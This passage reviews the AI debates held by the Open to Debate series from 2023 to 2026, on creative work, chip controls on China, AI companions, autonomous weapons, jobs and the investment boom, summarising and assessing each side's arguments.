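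The weekly programme continued on the same platforms. Shore Fire Media gave the launch date as April 14 and said the first three episodes would draw on some of the most popular earlier programmes. The organisation also planned to do more in education and activism and to improve the 2024 presidential debates. Clea Conner, then its chief executive, discussed the presidential debates with Reason, a libertarian magazine, which reported that the group wanted to host actual debates instead of "joint press conferences".

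### Creative work, December 2023

The first AI debate found under the new name, "Will AI Kill the Future of the Creative Arts?", appeared on December 8, 2023. It had timed opening and closing statements but no vote, and a few invited journalists and an archivist took the place of an audience. Jonathan Taplin, a film producer and former tour manager for Bob Dylan, answered yes, and Rebecca Fiebrink, a professor of creative computing at the University of the Arts London, answered no.

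Donvan began Open to Debate's *Will AI Kill the Future of the Creative Arts?* (2023) by saying that Meta had used his own book on autism, along with nearly 170,000 others, to train a language model. He was still working out how he felt about it.

Taplin's main complaint was that AI companies took artists' work without paying. He cited the photo agency Getty Images, which was suing Stability AI for using 12 million of its photographs to train an image generator. He also feared job losses. He said Marvel wanted to train a model on every screenplay it had ever paid for, so that a three-paragraph prompt could produce a first draft in hours instead of the usual nine months and $750,000. He said studios also wanted to scan extras once and reuse the scans forever. He argued that this would close the usual way into the profession, because actors often joined the union after a director gave them a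 single line while they were working as extras.

Fiebrink replied that people had long expected new technology to kill art. The painter Paul Delaroche supposedly declared painting dead in 1839, after seeing an early photograph, but painting survived and photography became an art too. She was most interested in small tools that speed up editing and leave more time for experiment. She had built software that let music teachers and therapists make instruments that disabled children could play with whatever movements each child found comfortable. Artists were also training systems on their own material. Stephanie Dinkins, for example, had used oral histories from three generations of women in her family to make a sculpture that visitors could talk to.

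The two agreed that AI would not create great art by itself and that artists should have a say or a share when companies use their work. When Donvan played a song that imitated the rapper Drake's voice, Fiebrink called it unethical and possibly illegal. She preferred the approach of the singer Grimes, who lets people use a model of her voice and splits the royalties with them.

Eileen Kinsella, an editor at Artnet, asked whether AI would harm creativity because its output was poor or because it was good enough to destroy artists' incomes. Taplin said the second was his main concern. He also said that almost any artist, and even his grandchild, could do better than AI. The two claims are compatible, because AI can take work from a better illustrator if customers will accept something cheaper.

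The comparison with photography is a weaker reply to that argument than to the claim that art itself will die, because painting survived but many portrait painters lost their trade. Donvan added that artists such as Andy Warhol had learned their craft on commercial jobs that AI might now do. Fiebrink agreed that this was a danger where AI could compete with an intern, though she said that many young artists already could not afford a traditional apprenticeship. She favoured stronger labour protections, ways for artists to opt out of training data and payment for those who opted in. She did not want AI to become a "smokescreen" for power grabs by big companies.

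Taplin's remark about his grandchild is out of date, because image, video and music generators have improved so much that they can now do a lot of ordinary commercial work. That improvement makes his economic argument stronger. He was also too hopeful in expecting AI companies and arts organisations to work out payment within two years. By the end of 2025 some publishers and record companies had signed licensing deals, and Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, but most artists still had no general right to be paid when their work was used to train AI.

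### Regulation, AGI, open models and existential risk

The series does not seem to have held a debate in 2023 or 2024 devoted to AI regulation, artificial general intelligence or existential risk. West and Acemoglu discussed regulation and superintelligence in 2022, and Fiebrink discussed rules for training data in 2023, but in debates on broader questions. The series also does not seem to have devoted a debate to open-source models, although there was a major dispute in AI policy in those years over whether companies should release the weights of powerful models for anyone to download.

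AI was also a topic at "Global Leaders Debate Money, Truth, and Power", a broader event on December 6, 2024, that Open to Debate produced with the Future Investment Initiative Institute, a Saudi nonprofit. Open to Debate listed AI among the event's "vital questions", along with sustainability and the global economy.

Other organisations did debate existential risk. Munk Debates, a separate Canadian series, held the best-known debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, on the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). The London company Intelligence Squared also held its own event on the subject.

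## Debates in 2025 and 2026: chips, companions, weapons, jobs and the investment boom

Open to Debate held five debates on AI between May 2025 and April 2026, after three in the previous three years. Only the debate on jobs has a published vote count. It is unclear whether the audiences at the other four voted.

### Chip exports to China, May 2025

Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* (2025) was the second debate of the Hopkins Forum. It took place on May 14, 2025, in Shriver Hall at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Lindsay Gorman, who ran the technology programme at the German Marshall Fund, argued yes with Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer who had sat on OpenAI's board. Susan Thornton, formerly a senior State Department official for East Asia, argued no with Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge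 Group.

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a government licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The rules set a limit on a chip's computing performance. At first they also took account of how fast it could exchange data with other chips, because training a large model requires linking thousands of them. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes for Nvidia, and much of the machinery a Chinese factory would need to make such chips. In the week of the debate, the Trump administration cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip sales to most other countries.

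Gorman argued that the controls were meant to slow China down so that American and allied companies could take the lead. "There is an advantage to a head start," she said, as quoted in The Debrief's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI and Stop a Chip War*. Hurd compared AI to nuclear fission. He thought the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people can, would gain an enormous advantage. He said America might handle it badly, but he was certain that the Chinese government would handle it badly.

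Both sides cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled American investors that January. According to the summary in Open to Debate's newsletter, Gorman pointed to the admission by DeepSeek's chief executive that the chip bans were a key obstacle. Thornton thought DeepSeek showed that the bans had given Chinese engineers a huge incentive to find ways around them. Both claims can be true, but the company is poor evidence about strict controls. It trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules and that Washington did not restrict until October 2023.

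Triolo said most experts believed that Chinese companies were only three months behind in developing advanced models. If so, the controls had not delayed them much. Gorman and Hurd could answer that the gap might have closed without the controls, and that even three months would matter if the first country to reach AGI kept its lead. Triolo's figure has held up well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap depends on what is measured, though, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a wider one in cybersecurity.

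The "no" side also emphasised the policy's drawbacks. Thornton said that American companies were giving up a third of the technology market and that allies who did not see China as an enemy resented the policy. Triolo warned that the contest over chips made a conflict over Taiwan more likely, because AI depends on factories a hundred miles off the Chinese coast. TSMC was building plants in Arizona, but The Debrief quoted TSMC's chief executive as saying that work there took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

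Triolo's claim that the controls had so far "precluded" any real collaboration on AI safety was too strong. While the controls were in force, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November the two countries' presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But these were small steps, so Thornton still had some reason to worry that nobody would be in a position to stop AI from causing major harm.

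Triolo also complained that nobody had clearly stated the goal of the controls. The "yes" team that Open to Debate (2025) originally announced was well placed to answer him. It consisted of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy under Sullivan. In 2022 Sullivan had said publicly that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Gorman and Hurd, who argued the "yes" side instead, had not designed the policy they were defending.

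The policy has since loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than those previously allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

### Dating a chatbot, June 2025

Open to Debate held its next debate on June 10, 2025, at the Village Underground, a room run by the Comedy Cellar in New York. The question, as listed in Open to Debate's *Dating an A.I. Chatbot*, was "Could Dating an A.I. Be Better Than Dating a Human?" Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, answered yes. Justin Garcia, an evolutionary biologist who directs the Kinsey Institute, a centre for research on sex and relationships, answered no. Garcia also advises the dating site Match.com, which has a commercial interest in human dating. The journalist Nayeema Raza moderated.

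The debate was mostly about AI companions, chatbots such as Replika designed to act as a friend or partner. TechCrunch's *AI companions*, by a reporter who attended, puts the share of American teenagers who use them at 72 percent. That figure comes from a Common Sense Media survey and includes teenagers who had tried one only once. About half were regular users.

In Open to Debate's *Could Dating an AI Be Better Than Dating a Human?*, Ha argued that an AI companion listens "without its ego", never judges and is always available. She asked the audience to compare it with a partner who claims to be listening while scrolling on a phone. She conceded that AI is not conscious and did not claim that it can "authentically love us", but she said people still experience being loved. Garcia replied that constant approval from a machine designed to please its user is not a reliable sign of how a relationship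 is going. He argued that people evolved to bond through shared struggle, discomfort and unpredictability, and that AI cannot offer these.

Ha and Garcia were using different standards for "better". Ha asked how the companion makes its user feel, while Garcia asked what it does to the user's life over time, including relationships with other people. Someone could feel happier with a chatbot every evening and still end up lonelier after a year, so Ha's examples did not refute Garcia, but Garcia did not show that this usually happens.

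Garcia accepted that companions could be "training wheels" for people who are anxious about dating and want to practise flirting or resolving a conflict, but he objected to making them permanent. He cited a Match.com survey in which nearly 70 percent of people said they would consider it infidelity if their partner engaged with an AI. He admitted that this helped Ha's case, since it suggests that people see relationships with AI as real, but he thought it also showed that they threaten human relationships.

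His argument about trust was weaker. He cited polls in which a third of Americans thought AI would destroy humanity and 65 percent had little trust in it to make ethical decisions, and joked that nobody wants to wake up beside someone who might kill them. But people can distrust AI in general and still trust the companion they talk to, just as they can distrust politicians and like their own representative. Ha pointed out that users were already telling companions their most intimate stories, which shows that they trust the product but not that they are right to. In 2023 Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play, and many users complained that their partner had changed overnight.

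Garcia said that people are biologically programmed to need touch and that a hug releases the hormone oxytocin. Ha answered that virtual reality and tactile devices were developing quickly. This was a fair reply because the question was about what "could" be better, but in making it Ha conceded that current chatbots lack something important.

Both speakers worried that people might use companions to rehearse violence. Garcia described research by a Kinsey colleague on how users can train chatbots to amplify non-consensual language. Ha thought regulation, transparent algorithms and ethical design could reduce the risk. TechCrunch noted that the White House soon published an AI Action Plan that aimed to remove much regulation. But in October 2025 California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when users might otherwise be misled, and requires their operators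 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### Weapons, September 2025

On September 15, 2025, the series debated "Wartime Kill Switch: Human or AI?" at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. The novelist Elliot Ackerman, a former Marine and CIA officer, argued for "human" alongside Laura Walker McDonald of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had helped set Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, argued for "AI" alongside Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

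Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025) describes two ways of controlling weapons. In one, weapons are always piloted remotely and a person stays in control until impact. In the other, a person activates the weapon and AI then carries out the mission. Neither option lets machines start attacks by themselves. The sides disagreed about how long before the strike the last human decision could come, and how much that decision could leave to the AI. The title was misleading, because a kill switch is a way to shut down or override a weapon, and a military could fit one to almost any system under either option.

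The "human" side argued that killing requires moral reasoning, empathy and responsibility, especially when soldiers have confusing information. The "AI" side argued that machines are precise, unemotional and fast, and could be more humane than the cruder weapons of the past. The claim about precision is partly factual, and tests in realistic conditions could support or refute it, but responsibility is harder to measure. Even if an autonomous weapon hit fewer civilians than a human pilot would, somebody would have to answer for those it did hit. A commander who knew what the weapon was likely to do could reasonably be held responsible, but that becomes less fair as its behaviour becomes harder to predict.

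Requiring human control until impact also has a practical drawback, because a remote pilot needs a radio link and both armies in Ukraine constantly jam such links. A drone that can finish an attack alone is therefore more useful, and a strict rule would mainly restrain the countries that obeyed it. But a person who stays in contact can call off a strike when a child walks into view.

The speakers' institutions hold less extreme positions than the debate's two options. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest, so it does not insist on a human pilot for every missile-defence system. Pentagon policy, which Horowitz helped revise in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike.

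Open to Debate rereleased the debate in April 2026 under a more accurate title, "Wartime Kill Decisions: Human or AI?" It did so because of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, in which, according to the episode description, both sides had made heavy use of drones, autonomous systems and AI-driven targeting.

### Work, February 2026

Donvan moderated "Will AI Make Work Obsolete?" on February 25, 2026, at the Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg Center in Washington, as part of the Hopkins Forum. The yes side consisted of Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and founded the Forward Party, and Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu. The no side consisted of Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who now chairs the Economic Security Project, and Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI evaluation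 company Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI.

The description of Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026) begins by wrongly attributing to Goldman Sachs an estimate that AI could cause the loss of about a quarter of the global labour market. The bank's 2023 report estimated that AI could automate up to a quarter of current work. This doesn't mean that a quarter of jobs would be lost, because most jobs combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. The report assumed that AI would replace about 7 percent of American workers and help 63 percent do their jobs.

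Long before ChatGPT, in his 2018 book *The War on Normal People*, Yang argued that automation had already destroyed millions of manufacturing jobs and would soon displace many truck drivers, call-centre staff and shop workers. He proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. His claim about factories is disputed, because competition from Chinese imports grew in the same years and also eliminated many jobs. His prediction about truck drivers was at least premature. Aurora, whose chief executive defended driverless cars in the 2019 debate, began running driverless trucks in Texas only in 2025, and nothing like a mass replacement of truckers had happened by the time of the Washington debate.

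Johnson's view is less fatalistic. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Acemoglu made much the same case about replacing workers that Acemoglu had put to West in 2022. They added that workers need enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains, and that governments could push companies to use AI differently. The book's main point is that the outcome is a choice, so it supports a warning about where AI is heading better than a prediction that work will end. Keen had attacked the word "will" in the 2018 automation debate for a similar reason.

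On the other side, Chris Hughes also favoured giving people money. His 2018 book *Fair Shot* proposed $500 a month for working adults on low and middle incomes, and it counted caring for children or elderly relatives as work. Yang justified his payment by predicting that jobs would disappear, while Hughes mainly cited the low and unstable pay of existing jobs.

Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" to describe blaming machines for decisions that people make. Applied to jobs, it means that managers who replace staff with software have chosen to do so and could have chosen otherwise. This is close to Johnson's position, although the two were on opposite sides.

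Topics in Open to Debate's *Debate on Artificial Intelligence and Workforce With Chris Hughes and Andrew Yang* included AI in education, self-driving cars and the unemployment rate. The unemployment rate favoured the "no" side, since it was only a little above 4 percent in the United States that winter. But it leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job, and employers can cut back on hiring beginners for some time before it changes much. Yang was worried about what could happen once machines can do most of an office worker's job, and a low rate in 2026 is little help in predicting that.

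The factual disagreement was therefore mainly about how much work AI would take over, how soon, and whether new jobs would appear quickly enough. The "no" side could point out that people still had jobs after the industrial and information revolutions. But as with Polyakova's example in 2018, that history is reassuring only if AI cannot do the new jobs too.

The rest of the disagreement depended on what "obsolete" means. In Open to Debate's description, people who fear AI expect nearly every job to be "at risk", while their opponents answer that "the individual drive to work remained powerful" after earlier upheavals. Both claims can be true, because a person can badly want to work and still find that nobody will pay for it.

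Even if AI could do every task better than people, employers might still hire people, because computing power would be limited and companies would save it for the most valuable tasks. Human work would then still be useful, and in that sense not obsolete. But if wages fell below the cost of living, most people could no longer support themselves by working, and for them Yang's "yes" would be right. People might also go on raising children, gardening and volunteering without pay. *Fair Shot* defines work broadly enough to include some of this, so work could survive even if most paid jobs did not. James Hughes, the sociologist in the 2016 debate, hoped for this outcome and called it the abolition of wage labour.

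A literal reading made the "yes" side much harder to argue. Someone who expected AI to eliminate a third of all jobs within ten years, which would be a catastrophe, could still vote no because two thirds would remain.

In the final vote, 62 percent of the audience answered no and 21 percent yes, according to Politico's *Playbook PM*, leaving 17 percent undecided or not counted on either side. Politico did not give the first vote, so the figures do not show which side gained more support and therefore won under the series' rule. If the audience had begun at 70 percent no and 10 percent yes, for example, Yang and Johnson, who argued yes, would have beaten Chris Hughes and Chowdhury with a gain of 11 points. The final vote shows only that most of the audience did not expect work to become obsolete, however they understood the word. The audience was also unusual, since the guests Politico spotted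 included a Johns Hopkins computer scientist and several reporters, whose own work AI was already changing.

One reader commented on Open to Debate's page that debates about AI and jobs focus on people with degrees, and asked what would happen to those without that option. The complaint was reasonable because, although chatbots have so far mostly affected writing, programming and office work, driverless vehicles threaten one of the better-paid jobs open to Americans who did not go to college.

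### The investment boom, April 2026

WNYC's page dates "Will the AI Bubble Burst?" to April 16, 2026. Ryan Cummings, chief of staff at an economic policy institute at Stanford University, answered yes. Magnus Grimeland, founder of the venture capital firm Antler, answered no. Grimeland invests in young technology companies, so he had a financial stake in the question.

According to Open to Debate's *Will the AI Bubble Burst?*, the "yes" side argued that share prices had risen faster than the companies' earnings, and that the enormous cost of computing and energy could prevent lasting profits. The "no" side argued that AI differs from earlier bubbles because companies throughout the economy already use it and the new infrastructure will sustain demand.

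A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what future profits can justify, so wide use of a technology does not rule one out. In the 1840s British investors lost fortunes on railways that carried passengers for generations. The American Nasdaq share index fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, while the number of internet users kept growing. To answer Cummings, Grimeland had to show that customers would pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres, which a list of industries using AI does not do. New data centres also add to the supply of computing, which would worsen a glut if demand fell short. They may be a riskier investment than railways in one respect, because AI chips become outdated in a few years, while track lasts for decades.

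The debate question set no date, which gave Grimeland an advantage. Even if share prices fell sharply and then recovered, the two sides could still disagree about whether a bubble had burst. It would have been easier to settle a question about whether the largest AI companies would lose half their value by a given year.

The jobs debate seven weeks earlier had considered the possibility that AI could do almost everything. If that happened soon, it would remove one of the main doubts about the boom, which is whether the technology will be useful enough to pay for itself. But investors could still lose money if several companies sold equally capable systems and competition pushed prices down until most of the benefit went to customers.

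### Subjects not yet debated

Donvan named these five when he listed the past year's AI debates for WNYC in May 2026. The Hopkins Forum had also debated in December 2025 whether the government should break up Big Tech, a question that affects several leading AI developers but is much broader than AI. Donvan said the next events would be on the US government taking stakes in private companies, as it had with the chipmaker Intel, and on China.

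None of the five debates was mainly about slowing AI development, regulating it, releasing powerful models for anyone to download, or the risk that superintelligent AI escapes human control. No later debate on these subjects had been found by early December 2026. Hurd came closest to discussing loss of control in the chip debate, when he described AGI as "really powerful AI that's gonna be hard for a human to control". He used the danger as a reason for America to build AGI first, and whether anyone should build it was not part of the debate question.
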